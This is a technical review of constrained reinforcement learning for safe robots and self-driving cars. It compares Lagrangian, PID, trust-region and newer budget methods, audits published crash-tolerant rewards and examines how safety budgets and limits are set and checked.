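Real policies change gradually, so their costs tend to rise and fall in waves. Suppose each round slightly raises the probability of the short route when the multiplier is below 4 and slightly lowers it when the multiplier is above 4. If the robot starts with few collisions, the multiplier falls until the collision rate reaches 0.25. By then the multiplier is well below 4, so the collision rate keeps rising until the multiplier has climbed back to 4. The rate then starts to fall, but it is still above 0.25, so the multiplier rises past 4.

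Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed this quarter-cycle delay when training a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints. They recognised the delay from control engineering. The plain update adds up all past excesses over the budget, which engineers call integral control. A badly tuned integral controller oscillates in the same way.

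Their analysis builds on work by Platt and Barr from 1988. It treats training as continuous in time and the limit as an equality. Let x be the excess of the collision rate over the budget, x″ its acceleration and α the multiplier's step size. For the two routes, the analysis gives:

x″ + αx = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction, which oscillates forever. Curvature in the trade-off between return and cost acts as friction, but here the trade-off is a straight line, so there is none. When a robot can adjust its clearance continuously, the trade-off is curved and the oscillations die down. Platt and Barr proved that if the friction is positive in every direction, the method converges to a solution that meets the limit.

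Updating the multiplier slowly also helps with convergence. Stooke and colleagues note that earlier convergence proofs for the Lagrangian method relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy. With a slow multiplier, however, many policies may exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect. In their experiments, a very fast multiplier removed the oscillations but lowered the final return, because the penalty swung between its extremes and the robot could no longer learn steadily from reward.

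### Proportional, integral and derivative terms

The remedy that Stooke and colleagues propose is PID control, one of the most widely used techniques in engineering. The multiplier becomes a sum of three terms:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

- **The proportional term** uses Δ, the current cost minus the budget. It raises the penalty as soon as the policy goes over budget and relaxes it as soon as the policy is back under.
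- **The integral term** uses I, the running total of all the Δs, which the software never lets fall below zero. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule reduces to the plain Lagrangian method.
- **The derivative term** uses ∂, the increase in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. It can therefore raise the penalty while the policy is still within budget, and it never resists a fall in cost.

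In the spring equation, the proportional term adds friction:

x″ + K_P x′ + αx = 0

Here x′ is the speed at which the excess changes. The oscillation now dies out even on a straight-line trade-off.

The derivative term responds to a rising collision rate before the robot exceeds its budget. Suppose the rate has risen from 0.10 to 0.20, the budget is 0.25, and the integral I was 4 before this round. The current Δ is −0.05, so I falls to 3.95. With K_I at 1, the plain method sets the multiplier to 3.95, which still favours the short route. With K_P at 1 and K_D at 2, the PID multiplier is −0.05 + 3.95 + 0.20 = 4.10, which favours the long route.

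The integral term remains necessary because it is the only one that accumulates past values of Δ. The two-route robot needs a multiplier of 4 to stay at its budget, but Δ is zero there, so a proportional term alone would also be zero. With K_P at 10 and no integral term, the multiplier reaches 4 only at a collision rate of 0.65.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym. They compared integral control with proportional-integral control on four tasks, varying the integral step size, K_I, by orders of magnitude. They averaged four runs at each setting. The proportional term reduced the total excess cost over training on all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated. On a task with the 12-jointed robot, adding the derivative term also removed the initial overshoot. Stooke and colleagues chose the settings by hand and left a rigorous analysis of the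 new terms to later work, so the evidence for PID control is mainly experimental.

Later results are mixed. Belouadah and colleagues used a PID method as a baseline on nine simulated tasks, and on seven of them it got back within budget faster than the plain Lagrangian method. But on PointGoal, where a simple robot must reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards, the PID method's return was 6.4, compared with 21.8 for the plain method. PID settings that work well on one task may work badly on another, and researchers presenting a rival method have less reason to tune their baselines.

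The settings also depend on the units of reward, as fixed penalty coefficients do. If all rewards are ten times larger, the multiplier has to climb ten times as far, so the same step size is ten times too small. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost part of each policy update to have the same overall size as the reward part. With this correction, training on PointGoal was almost identical when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10, whereas without it the three runs differed greatly. A designer who sets a budget doesn't have to choose a penalty coefficient, but still has to choose how the multiplier is adjusted.

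### Putting the limit inside each update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, carries no multiplier over from one round to the next. In every round it looks for the new policy with the highest estimated return that satisfies two conditions:

- its estimated cost is at most d;
- its action probabilities differ from the current policy's by at most a small amount δ on average, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

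The second condition defines a trust region, the set of policies similar enough to the current policy that their return and cost can be predicted from its recorded episodes.

In the two-route example, CPO could start from a policy that always takes the long route and raise the probability of the short route a little in each round. It would stop at 0.25, because any further increase would break the first condition. With exact cost estimates, it would not overshoot or cycle. But if it started from the short route, there might be no policy within budget in the trust region. According to Belouadah and colleagues, CPO then ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost most, until the problem has a solution again.

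Achiam and colleagues first derive a stricter update, which subtracts a penalty for every change to the policy. If the starting policy is feasible, they prove that all later policies are feasible too and that the return never falls. But the penalty is so steep for discount factors near 1 that the policy would hardly move. CPO replaces it with the trust region and accepts a weaker guarantee. If a round solves its problem exactly, the new policy's expected discounted cost is at most:

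d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor. In each situation, the new policy's actions have an average extra future cost compared with the old policy's, and ε is the largest absolute value of that average across all situations.

In practice this bound is often too loose to be useful. Belouadah and colleagues ran CPO with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, for which the bound is d + 1,400ε. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. The bound is therefore uninformative once ε exceeds about 0.07, which means that in some situation the new policy's actions add 0.07 of a collision. To keep the permitted excess below one collision, ε would have to be under 0.0007.

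The guarantee also assumes exact averages and an exact solution, while the software estimates the averages from a sample of episodes and solves a simpler approximation of the problem. Even this approximation takes a lot of computation, because it has to account for how every network parameter affects the action probabilities. In the same experiments, CPO's cost was 19.6 on Ant, within the limit of 25, but it exceeded the limit on several other tasks, reaching 33.3 on one of them. Putting the limit inside the update removes the multiplier's delay but makes the result depend more on the quality of the cost estimate.

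### Reacting sooner

Several recent methods keep PPO-style updates, which need less computation, and try to shorten the delay in other ways. They differ in whether they keep a multiplier that carries over information from earlier updates, and in whether they act before or after the policy goes over budget.

In CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, an extra penalty applies only when the cost is over budget, and it grows in proportion to the excess. Its strength also depends on how sensitive the cost is to changes in the network's parameters. If the cost is 10 over budget and changes by 2 for each unit of movement in the parameters, the shortest way back to the budget is 5 units. If the cost changes by only 0.5 per unit, the shortest way back is 20 units. The penalty is meant to remove a chosen fraction of the excess in each step, so it is stronger where the cost responds weakly and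 weaker where a strong correction would overshoot.

The CSPO experiments covered nine tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per task. CSPO's reported cost was within the limit on all nine, and on the four navigation tasks it had the highest return of any method within budget. The paper also describes CSPO's returns on the running tasks as consistently the best, but on HalfCheetah, one of those tasks, its return was 2,008, while a competing method that was also within budget reached 2,871.

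After going over budget on PointGoal, CSPO took an average of 3.1 rounds to recover, compared with 7.1 for the plain Lagrangian method. CSPO's recovery still took about 60 episodes. Faster recovery also did not always mean fewer rounds over budget. CSPO had fewer than the plain method on PointGoal (66 compared with 112), about the same number on Ant (about 122 each), and more on PointButton, another navigation task (104 compared with 83).

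The convergence theorem for CSPO assumes that some policy stays within budget by a margin, that the return and cost functions are smooth with bounded slopes, and that the multiplier is capped. Training then gets within a tolerance of a point that satisfies the standard conditions for a constrained optimum. This point need not be the best policy, because a neural network can have many such points. The bound on the number of training steps grows as the inverse sixth power of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 64. The proof covers a simplified version of the algorithm and lets the multiplier change faster than the policy, whereas earlier proofs required the multiplier to change more slowly.

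Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA), the method of Yu and colleagues, begins to penalise cost before the policy goes over budget. It computes the multiplier afresh in each round from the latest batch of episodes:

λ = β (c + m − d)

Here c is the average cost, m is a second average that gives more weight to episodes with a high return after the penalty, and β controls how strongly the multiplier responds to these averages. The software keeps the multiplier between zero and a fixed maximum. If every episode costs 20, the budget is 25 and β is 0.1, the multiplier is 0.1 × (20 + 20 − 25) = 1.5. When all episodes cost the same, the penalty starts once that cost exceeds half the budget.

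With this method, Ant was over budget in only 6.7% of updates and Walker2d in 13.0%, whereas the plain Lagrangian method had put them over budget in about 39% and 42%. The early start does not explain all of the improvement, because a version that Yu and colleagues tested with the penalty starting at a fixed half of the budget was still over budget in 24.8% of updates on Ant. On HASARD, a set of tasks that the policy sees through first-person camera images, SDLA was the only method compared whose average cost was within budget in all 18 settings. This comparison is weaker evidence because it sets new runs of SDLA against archived runs of the other methods.

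SDLA drops the integral term's memory, so it can settle above the budget. On the two routes, c and m cannot exceed 1, so a β of 0.1 gives a multiplier of at most 0.175. The robot needs a multiplier of 4, so it would always take the short route. Costs in the benchmarks are far larger, so the same β gives far larger multipliers there. Yu and colleagues prove a limit on the remaining excess, which shrinks as β grows, and show that one value of β gives exactly the best feasible policy. For the two routes, this value is about 16, the optimal multiplier of 4 divided by the budget of 0.25. Calculating it this way requires knowing the optimal multiplier, and one reason for using a budget was to avoid having to know that.

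The convergence theorem covers problems with finitely many situations and actions, in which the policy is a table of probabilities. Every situation must be a possible starting point, and the objective must include a bonus for randomness. The policy and the multiplier must also respond weakly enough to each other that a disturbance shrinks as it passes between them. A larger β reduces the leftover excess but makes this last condition harder to meet. The theorem doesn't apply to the experiments, because they used neural networks.

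Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) drop the multiplier. Their method, IP3O, applies a fixed factor of 20 to a function of the estimated excess over the budget. The function equals the excess when the policy is over budget and curves smoothly down towards −α when it is under, so the robot earns a small and diminishing bonus for staying further under budget. They argue that penalties that start only at the budget cause abrupt changes in training, and that an earlier incentive steadies it.

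Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that the method has the same solutions as the constrained problem if some policy is strictly within budget and the factor is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. The two-route problem meets both conditions, with a factor of 20 and an optimal multiplier of 4, but the result does not hold there. With α at 0.1, the bonus for fewer collisions outweighs the lost return until the collision rate falls to 0.09, so the robot earns about 6.4 instead of 7. With α at 0.5, it always takes the long route and earns 6. The proof uses an inequality that fails when the cost is slightly below the budget. They acknowledge in an appendix that the incentive limits the reward because the policy keeps reducing cost after meeting the budget.

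In their experiments, IP3O had the lowest overall violations on two of three sets of benchmark tasks. They used a different α for each set. With α = 0.1, the value for the navigation tasks, the policies often exceeded the limit. The right α evidently depends on the task, much as the right penalty coefficient does.

### What a met budget does not establish

Even a reliable algorithm guarantees only that the average cost the software measured over the training episodes is within the limit. A policy can meet that limit and still be unsafe in several ways.

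**Safety during training.** The CMDP requires only that the final policy be feasible. Stooke and colleagues define a harder problem in which every policy during training must also be within budget, but their method reduces violations and does not eliminate them. Even SDLA was over budget in 27.1% of updates on a swimming task. These violations harm nobody in a simulator, but a robot that learns in a home or a factory would commit them there, so its engineers would need a separate safeguard, such as a controller that can overrule the policy.

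**Safety in the worst episodes.** A policy can meet an average budget and still have a few very bad episodes. For example, the robot might jam against a cabinet in one episode out of a hundred. The experiments on CSPO, SDLA and IP3O report average costs and how much these averages vary between training runs, but not how much the cost varies between episodes. Measuring rare failures also takes many more episodes than one round of training provides. To be 95% confident that fewer than one episode in a hundred contains a violation, a team would need to observe about 300 episodes in a row without one.

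**Safety in new surroundings.** The expected cost depends on the rooms, objects and physics of the simulator. Suppose the delivery robot takes the short route on a quarter of its trips, and it moves to a building where that route causes two collisions instead of one. Its average cost doubles to 0.5 collisions per trip. The multiplier would have corrected this during training, but in most systems it stops changing when training ends. Only tests under altered conditions, like those Zhang and colleagues ran on VLAs, can show how much the cost rises.

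**Safety when the cost is a learned estimate.** If a neural network detects collisions and misses one in five, a robot that appears to meet a budget of 0.25 collisions per trip really has about 0.31. The error can grow during training, because the policy is not penalised for collisions the detector misses. If the detector misses contacts behind the robot, for example, training will favour reversing into things whenever that saves time. Errors in the critics matter too, even when the simulator counts every collision correctly. Belouadah and colleagues warn that their correction relies on accurate estimates of how the cost responds to changes in the policy, and that these estimates become noisy when costs are rare or jump suddenly, as with serious accidents.

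## What designers write down: published rewards, costs and limits

Every method described so far depends on a penalty coefficient or a budget that somebody chose. Many papers print these numbers, so a reader can work out, without running a robot, what behaviour they favour or permit. The reader can't tell from this calculation how well training succeeded, and a trained robot may be more or less careful than its objective requires.

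### Crash rates implied by driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They included every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus several from specialist driving venues, and arbitrarily picked ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers about the other nine.

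Their simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They presume that everyone affected would rather leave the car parked. They tested rewards from nine of the ten papers, because collisions appeared to be impossible in the other paper's task. Seven of the nine rewards gave the drive that ends in a crash a higher return than staying parked. The table shows five of the nine.

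| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Motorway with overtaking | 0 | 673.9 | 1,357.9 |
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31.4 |
| Crossing an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |

The town-driving reward comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. According to Knox and colleagues, the reward gives 1 point for each metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for a total wreck. A car that covers 500 metres and then destroys itself finishes about 500 points ahead of a parked one. Training on this reward still discourages crashes, because a crash ends the episode and the car loses the points it would have earned on the rest of the trip. Nearly all of the deterrent comes from that lost progress, so the collision coefficient alone is a poor measure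 of how strongly the reward discourages crashes.

The rewards for crowds and intersections do rank parking above crashing. For these two, Knox and colleagues asked how much risk the reward accepts before parking becomes the better choice. Suppose the car arrives safely with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. With G for the return, driving and parking score the same when:

G(parked) = p G(arrival) + (1 − p) G(crash)

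At this indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) safe trips for every crash. Adding half a trip for the drive that ends in the crash and then multiplying by the trip length gives the distance per collision.

### The intersection reward, reworked

The intersection reward, which Isele and colleagues published in 2018, is simple enough to work through by hand. It deducts 0.01 at every step of 0.2 seconds, deducts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a safe crossing takes 4 seconds and covers 20 metres, and that a parked car waits until the 20-second time limit. The three returns are then:

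- parked: 100 × (−0.01) = −1
- crash halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1
- safe arrival: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8

Driving and not driving score equally at p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, which is roughly five safe crossings per crash. Counting the half trip that ends in the crash, the car covers 5.56 trips of 20 metres, or 111 metres, per crash. Under this reward, a car that averages 120 metres between crashes therefore scores better than one that does not drive.

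The strictest of the nine rewards was the one for driving through a crowd, at 1.02 km per collision. (The published working gives its crash return as −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The reward's own formula gives about −2,342, and this value does lead to 1.02 km.)

As a human benchmark, Knox and colleagues estimated a drunk teenager's crash rate. They took the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most often per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37. Under the crowd reward, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would be acceptable, which implies that the teenager averages about 2,000 km per crash.

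In the intersection calculation, a collision penalty of C puts the indifference point at one collision per C/90 km. Moving that point to one collision per 2,000 km would require raising the penalty from 10 to about 180,000.

The human figures are rough. They exclude crashes not reported to the police, and they average over all kinds of road, while a 20-metre intersection is unusually dangerous. But these differences could hardly explain such a large gap.

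The result also depends on settings that seem unrelated to safety, such as the time limit. The same intersection task has a 60-second limit when parked vehicles or other objects block the view, so a car that waits until time runs out loses 3 points instead of 1. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the indifference point falls to about 47 metres per collision, and the tolerated crash rate more than doubles even though the collision penalty is still 10.

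One practical reason for small penalties is that a car crashes often early in training, and if it loses 180,000 points for every crash, it may learn only to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the collision weight gradually until it reaches its true value. Raising the weight gradually resembles using a Lagrange multiplier, except that the designer must know the final weight in advance.

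Designers seldom derived their weights from an estimate of harm. Researchers on eight of the papers described their design process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Weights tuned this way suit one algorithm, one simulator and one length of training run, and how they will work elsewhere is unknown. Knox and colleagues were also confident that 13 of the 19 rewards contained hints about driving style, such as points for staying in the middle of the lane or a deduction for changing lanes. These hints can work against safety, for example when the car should move over to avoid a pedestrian.

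The audit covers research prototypes, and the papers studied closely date from 2017 to 2020. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be judged by road-safety standards. The findings don't show how companies design rewards for the cars they put on public roads.

### Where published budgets come from

A designer who sets a budget doesn't have to choose a penalty for each crash, but must decide how many crashes to allow. Zhang and colleagues used a policy trained for task reward alone as their reference, and set the budget at 20% of the level where its cost settled. They describe this as common practice and as a way to avoid arbitrary absolute values. On the object-finding task, the reference policy settled at 11.6 violations per episode, so the budget was about 2.3.

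A relative budget requires a large improvement on current practice, and it adjusts automatically if a simulator uses shorter time steps and so counts more violations for the same contact. But it doesn't set a fixed level of safety. On the task of finding and fetching an object, the reference policy averaged about 43 violations per episode, so a budget of one fifth allows nearly 9. On the task of picking up an object, the average was about 7, so the same fraction allows about 1.4. A reference policy with more violations would also produce a looser budget.

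It is also hard to say how much harm 2.3 violations represent. A robot stuck against a wall in a narrow corner adds 1 to the cost at every step in which it collides, while one that knocks a knife off a table adds only 1 in total, at the step where the event ends. Two scrapes against a wall therefore add as much to an episode's cost as two falling knives.

The budget in *SafeDojo* (2026) is less directly tied to physical events. This method trains a VLA inside a world model, a neural network that predicts the video a robot would see after a given series of actions. Another network, the safety head, estimates at each step the probability that the robot will touch an obstacle. The cost of an imagined episode is the mean of its 16 highest probabilities, and the budget for the average cost is 0.2.

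An episode with three certain contacts and no other risk scores 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the budget. One with four scores 0.25, which is over it. The score reaches its maximum of 1 at 16 certain contacts, so hitting an obstacle for 16 steps scores the same as hitting it for 160. Training averages the score over 16 imagined attempts at the same task, so three of them could consist of continuous collisions and the average would still be within the budget, provided the safety head predicted no risk in the other 13.

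These figures also depend on the predicted probabilities being accurate. *SafeDojo* tested the safety head with a standard measure, ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen step with contact receives a higher score than a randomly chosen step without. The results ranged from 91% to 97%, which is good evidence that the network ranks steps correctly. But halving every probability would leave these results unchanged while letting about twice as much contact through the budget. The researchers also caution that their chosen policy met the budget inside the world model, which does not establish that the robot will meet a limit on expected cost in deployment.

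Many studies on Safety Gym use the same cost limit. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work set it at 25, and they choose zero for their own tests. They define cost as the number of time steps in an episode during which the robot violates a safety constraint. In episodes of 1,000 steps, like those in the CSPO experiments, a limit of 25 lets the robot spend 2.5% of its time in violation, whether in one slow pass through a forbidden area or 25 brief ones.

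All nine CSPO tasks shared this limit, although cost means straying into hazards in some and running too fast in others. The right limit is unlikely to be 25 steps for both. A shared limit makes algorithms easier to compare, which is the purpose of a benchmark. It is misleading only if readers take "within budget" to mean that a robot is safe.

### One point per violation, or weights for severity

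All three budgets use costs that count every violation equally. Zhang and colleagues say they chose 0-or-1 costs for clarity and because severity depends on context, since breaking glassware in a laboratory is worse than dropping a cup at home. They accept that real deployments will need costs weighted by severity, which they say their method can use. *SafeDojo* lists the lack of information about contact force among its method's limitations.

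When every violation counts equally, the total can fall even as a dangerous type becomes more frequent. In one breakdown by Zhang and colleagues, the policy trained for reward alone averaged 12.01 violations per episode, and the policy trained to a budget averaged 1.77. Contact with dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove, rose from 0.020 to 0.065 per episode, although the accompanying text describes a substantial reduction in every category. These contacts are so rare that chance may explain the rise. They also have little influence on training, because eliminating them would reduce the budget-trained policy's total by less than 4%.

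Weighting would change the comparison only if the weight were very large. If one contact with dangerous equipment counts as w ordinary violations, the two policies cost the same when:

11.99 + 0.020w = 1.705 + 0.065w

Solving for w gives about 229, and the policy trained to a budget is safer at any weight below that. A designer who thinks a burn is 50 times as bad as a bump can therefore accept the overall result without choosing an exact weight, but one who thinks a kitchen fire is 1,000 times as bad cannot.

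Severity weights have the same weakness as penalty coefficients, since somebody has to decide how many bumps equal one burn. A budget of 10 weighted points would also let a robot swap one kind of harm for another at that rate. Separate budgets prevent this, because avoiding bumps would not increase the robot's allowance for burns. Zhang and colleagues formally state the problem with separate limits, but their training procedure adds all the types of harm together and adjusts a single multiplier. Separate limits would also be harder to train against when events are rare, because most batches of episodes would contain none.

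### Limits in newtons

Standards for industrial robots set some limits in physical units. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016, covers robots that share a workspace with people. It gives maximum contact forces and pressures for different parts of the body. If a robot traps a worker against a fixed surface, the force limit is 140 newtons for the chest, about the weight of a 14-kilogram object, and 65 newtons for the face. In a brief impact, where the body can recoil, the limits for most regions are twice as high. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates the specification's requirements for shared workspaces, including limits on contact.

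A force limit means the same thing whatever the robot's time step, training method or previous record. It applies to every contact, so a gentle touch in one episode cannot offset a hard blow in the next. Setting the limits still takes judgement. The pressure limits come from experiments that recorded when volunteers began to feel pain, and a committee could have chosen the onset of bruising instead. But people outside the committee can see which harm it chose and dispute the choice.

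The limits don't transfer directly to a household robot, because they concern adults at work and don't cover children or dishes. A designer could still use them to define a cost, for instance by counting a contact only if its force exceeds the limit for the part of the body involved. The simulator would then have to calculate contact forces accurately, which is harder than detecting that two objects have touched.

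Designers also write limits as distances. Yang and colleagues require the robot to stay more than a set distance from every obstacle at all times. Their path planner can use a wider margin to allow for errors in sensing and steering. Inspectors can measure distance directly, but a distance limit, like a collision count, doesn't account for how hard the robot would hit.

### Is a limit easier to audit than a coefficient?

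Ramirez and colleagues argue that outsiders can check a budget more easily than a coefficient, and the driving audit by Knox and colleagues supports them. To learn how each reward ranks outcomes, Knox and colleagues had to write to researchers, estimate speeds and trip lengths, and compare each drive with a parked car. They still didn't learn how often any car crashes. An inspector can check a budget of 0.25 collisions per trip by running the robot and counting its collisions.

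Some published budgets are harder to check than others. Anyone with the simulator can count violations in Safety Gym. Checking the budget of Zhang and colleagues also requires the reference policy's cost, to confirm that the limit is 20% of it. *SafeDojo*'s limit of 0.2 applies to the mean of 16 probabilities predicted inside a world model. An inspector watching the physical robot could count contacts, but couldn't convert that count exactly into the mean.

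Coefficients are easier to check when they have meaningful units. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome of a drive in money. Government agencies already put a monetary value on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. If a designer used $1 million, a regulator could see that the designer had undervalued lives by official standards. Nobody can make a similar comparison for a limit of 25 steps in violation. But some harms are hard to price. The penalties for breaking traffic law, for example, include fines, lost time and sometimes prison, and Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to convert them into a single unit.

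Whether outsiders can check a number depends at least as much on its units as on whether it is a limit or a coefficient. Even a count in familiar units can be misleading. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report each collision and how far the cars travel per disengagement, meaning each time the automatic system switches off or a safety driver takes over. A safety driver who takes over early prevents collisions but makes the disengagement figure worse. Neither figure accounts for how difficult the roads were.

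Strict limits also take a long time to verify. Confirming a 1% limit on unsafe episodes takes about 300 episodes, all of them safe. Similarly, if crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, confirming a crash rate takes about three times the target distance between crashes, driven without a crash. Showing that a car is at least as safe as the drunk teenager, estimated to crash once every 2,000 km, takes about 6,000 km of crash-free driving. For a sober teenager, estimated to crash once every 74,000 km or so, it takes about 220,000 km.

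## Simulation experiments that compare fixed penalties with budgets

To see how fixed penalties and budgets affect what robots learn, researchers train one policy with each in the same simulator and compare the results. The budget usually gives the better combination of task success and safety. But how well a penalty works depends on its coefficient, and most researchers have tried very few values, so the size of the budget's advantage is uncertain.

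### Four coefficients on six simulated robots

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) made an early comparison of fixed penalties and budgets on six simulated robots, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid. The robots earned reward mainly for moving forward. The cost was torque, the turning force that the motors apply. Average torque had to stay below 25% to make the motors last longer.

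RCPO, the method Tessler and colleagues proposed, is Lagrangian. A single critic learns to predict the reward minus the penalty, and the multiplier starts at zero and changes much more slowly than the policy. For comparison, they also trained each robot with the penalty coefficient fixed at 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table gives average torque, then reward, and leaves out the coefficient of 0.00001, which put every robot over the limit.

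| Robot | No penalty | Coefficient 0.1 | Coefficient 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 13.9%, −2 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
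| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

No fixed coefficient met the limit on all six robots, and the results on one robot were a poor guide to the results on another. A coefficient of 0.1 met the limit on four robots, including Ant, which kept 77% of the reward it earned without a penalty, and HalfCheetah, which earned nothing. On Swimmer, the same coefficient cut the reward by more than 80% and still left torque above the limit.

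Tessler and colleagues suggest two reasons. Robots that can earn more reward need a larger penalty to offset it. Reward also grows during training, so a coefficient that suits a trained robot may be far too large early on, and the robot may learn only to stay still. A multiplier that starts at zero lets the robot learn to walk first.

RCPO met the limit on three robots and slightly exceeded it on the other three, which Tessler and colleagues describe as "near feasible". Walker2d was already within the limit without a penalty, so the limit should not have reduced its reward, yet RCPO earned 82% less reward and ended just over the limit. Perhaps high torque earlier in training raised the multiplier, which never came back down. On Ant, RCPO and the coefficient of 0.1 were almost equal.

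The wide gap between the tested coefficients also limits what the experiment can show. On HalfCheetah, torque fell from 40.8% with a coefficient of 0.00001 to 13.9% with one 10,000 times larger, 0.1. A coefficient of 0.01 might have brought it close to 25%. The results are good evidence that coefficients don't transfer between robots, but they don't rule out a suitable coefficient for each robot. RCPO, by contrast, used the same starting multiplier and step size on all six robots.

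### A household robot trained in three ways

Zhang and colleagues compared penalties and budgets on a much harder problem, a VLA that works from camera images and written instructions. Their benchmark, Safety-CHORES, draws on 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 3D objects. The robot must find an object, pick one up from a surface in front of it, or do both in turn, which they call fetching. The cost covers five hazards:

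- **Corners.** The robot gets stuck or collides in a confined space. The software counts a place as a corner if the robot can reach few of the points around it.
- **Blind spots.** The robot hits an obstacle that it saw earlier but can no longer see.
- **Fragile collections.** While handling one object, the robot damages breakable things nearby.
- **Critical points.** The robot dislodges something that was already unstable, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
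- **Dangerous equipment.** The robot touches a lit stove, exposed wiring or something similar.

Zhang and colleagues started with SPOC, a VLA trained only to imitate expert recordings, and compared three ways of continuing its training with reinforcement learning. Before this training, SPOC succeeded in 43% of object-finding episodes, with a cumulative cost of 13.5. FLaRe, an existing method, uses task reward alone. FLaRe-RS adds a fixed penalty for violations. The budget method uses a Lagrange multiplier that starts at 0.001, so it initially resembles FLaRe. Training took 25 million steps for fetching and 15 million for the other tasks. FLaRe-RS and the budget method used the same network size, learning rates and number of simulated robots.

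The table gives the task success rate, then cumulative cost.

| Task | No safety term | Fixed penalty | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object | 82.2%, 12.356 | 75.0%, 4.755 | 86.5%, 1.854 |
| Picking up an object | 91.2%, 7.076 | 91.8%, 7.496 | 92.8%, 0.372 |
| Fetching an object | 60.5%, 43.364 | 45.0%, 18.190 | 63.7%, 8.084 |

The budget method had the highest success rate and the lowest cost on every task. The fixed penalty reduced cost by about 60% on finding and fetching, but it also reduced success by 7 points on finding and more than 15 on fetching. On picking up, success barely changed and cost rose slightly. The penalty therefore seems to have been strong enough to interfere with the first two tasks but too weak to have much effect on the third, as one might expect if all three used the same coefficient. The published training settings don't include the coefficient, so readers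 can't check this explanation.

On the object-finding task, FLaRe-RS, which uses a fixed penalty, also had a cost about twice the budget of 2.3. A larger penalty coefficient might have brought the cost within budget, but it would probably have lowered success further. If so, tuning FLaRe-RS would not have matched the budget method, which already had higher success and lower cost.

### The 83.58% reduction in cost

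The most prominent figure in the paper is an 83.58% reduction in cost compared with FLaRe, the policy with no safety term. This figure is the fall in the sum of the three costs, from 62.796 to 10.310. Fetching accounts for two thirds of the fall because its violations are so numerous. The reductions on the separate tasks were 85% for finding, 95% for picking up and 81% for fetching. A simple average of these is 87%, so adding up the costs doesn't exaggerate the result, but it does make the figure mainly a statement about fetching. (Another table in the paper gives the budget method's fetching cost as 8.984, but only 8.084 produces the 83.58%.)

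Zhang and colleagues also report a 3.85% improvement in task success, which is a relative increase. In percentage points, success rose by 4.3 on finding, 1.6 on picking up and 3.2 on fetching, or about 3 on average.

A gain of this size could easily be chance. The correlations and p-values reported for one set of test episodes imply that it contained about 190, which gives a measured success rate of 86% a margin of error of about 5 points either way. If all three tests were of similar size, the experiment doesn't establish that a budget improves success over training on reward alone. It is better evidence that the budget method succeeds more often than the fixed penalty, because it led by 11.5 points on finding and 18.7 on fetching. Retraining a policy from scratch can also change its results, and the main table gives only one figure for each method, with no measure of this variation.

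Some evidence suggests that the low costs did not come from a lucky training run. Zhang and colleagues replaced their multiplier update with two others, PID control and an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a further penalty term. Both had lower costs than the fixed penalty on all three tasks. On finding an object, PID control had a cost of 1.64 and the augmented Lagrangian 3.33, compared with 4.755 for the fixed penalty. However, the augmented Lagrangian exceeded the budget of 2.3, and PID control's success rate on picking up an object fell to 86.2%, below the fixed penalty's 91.8%.

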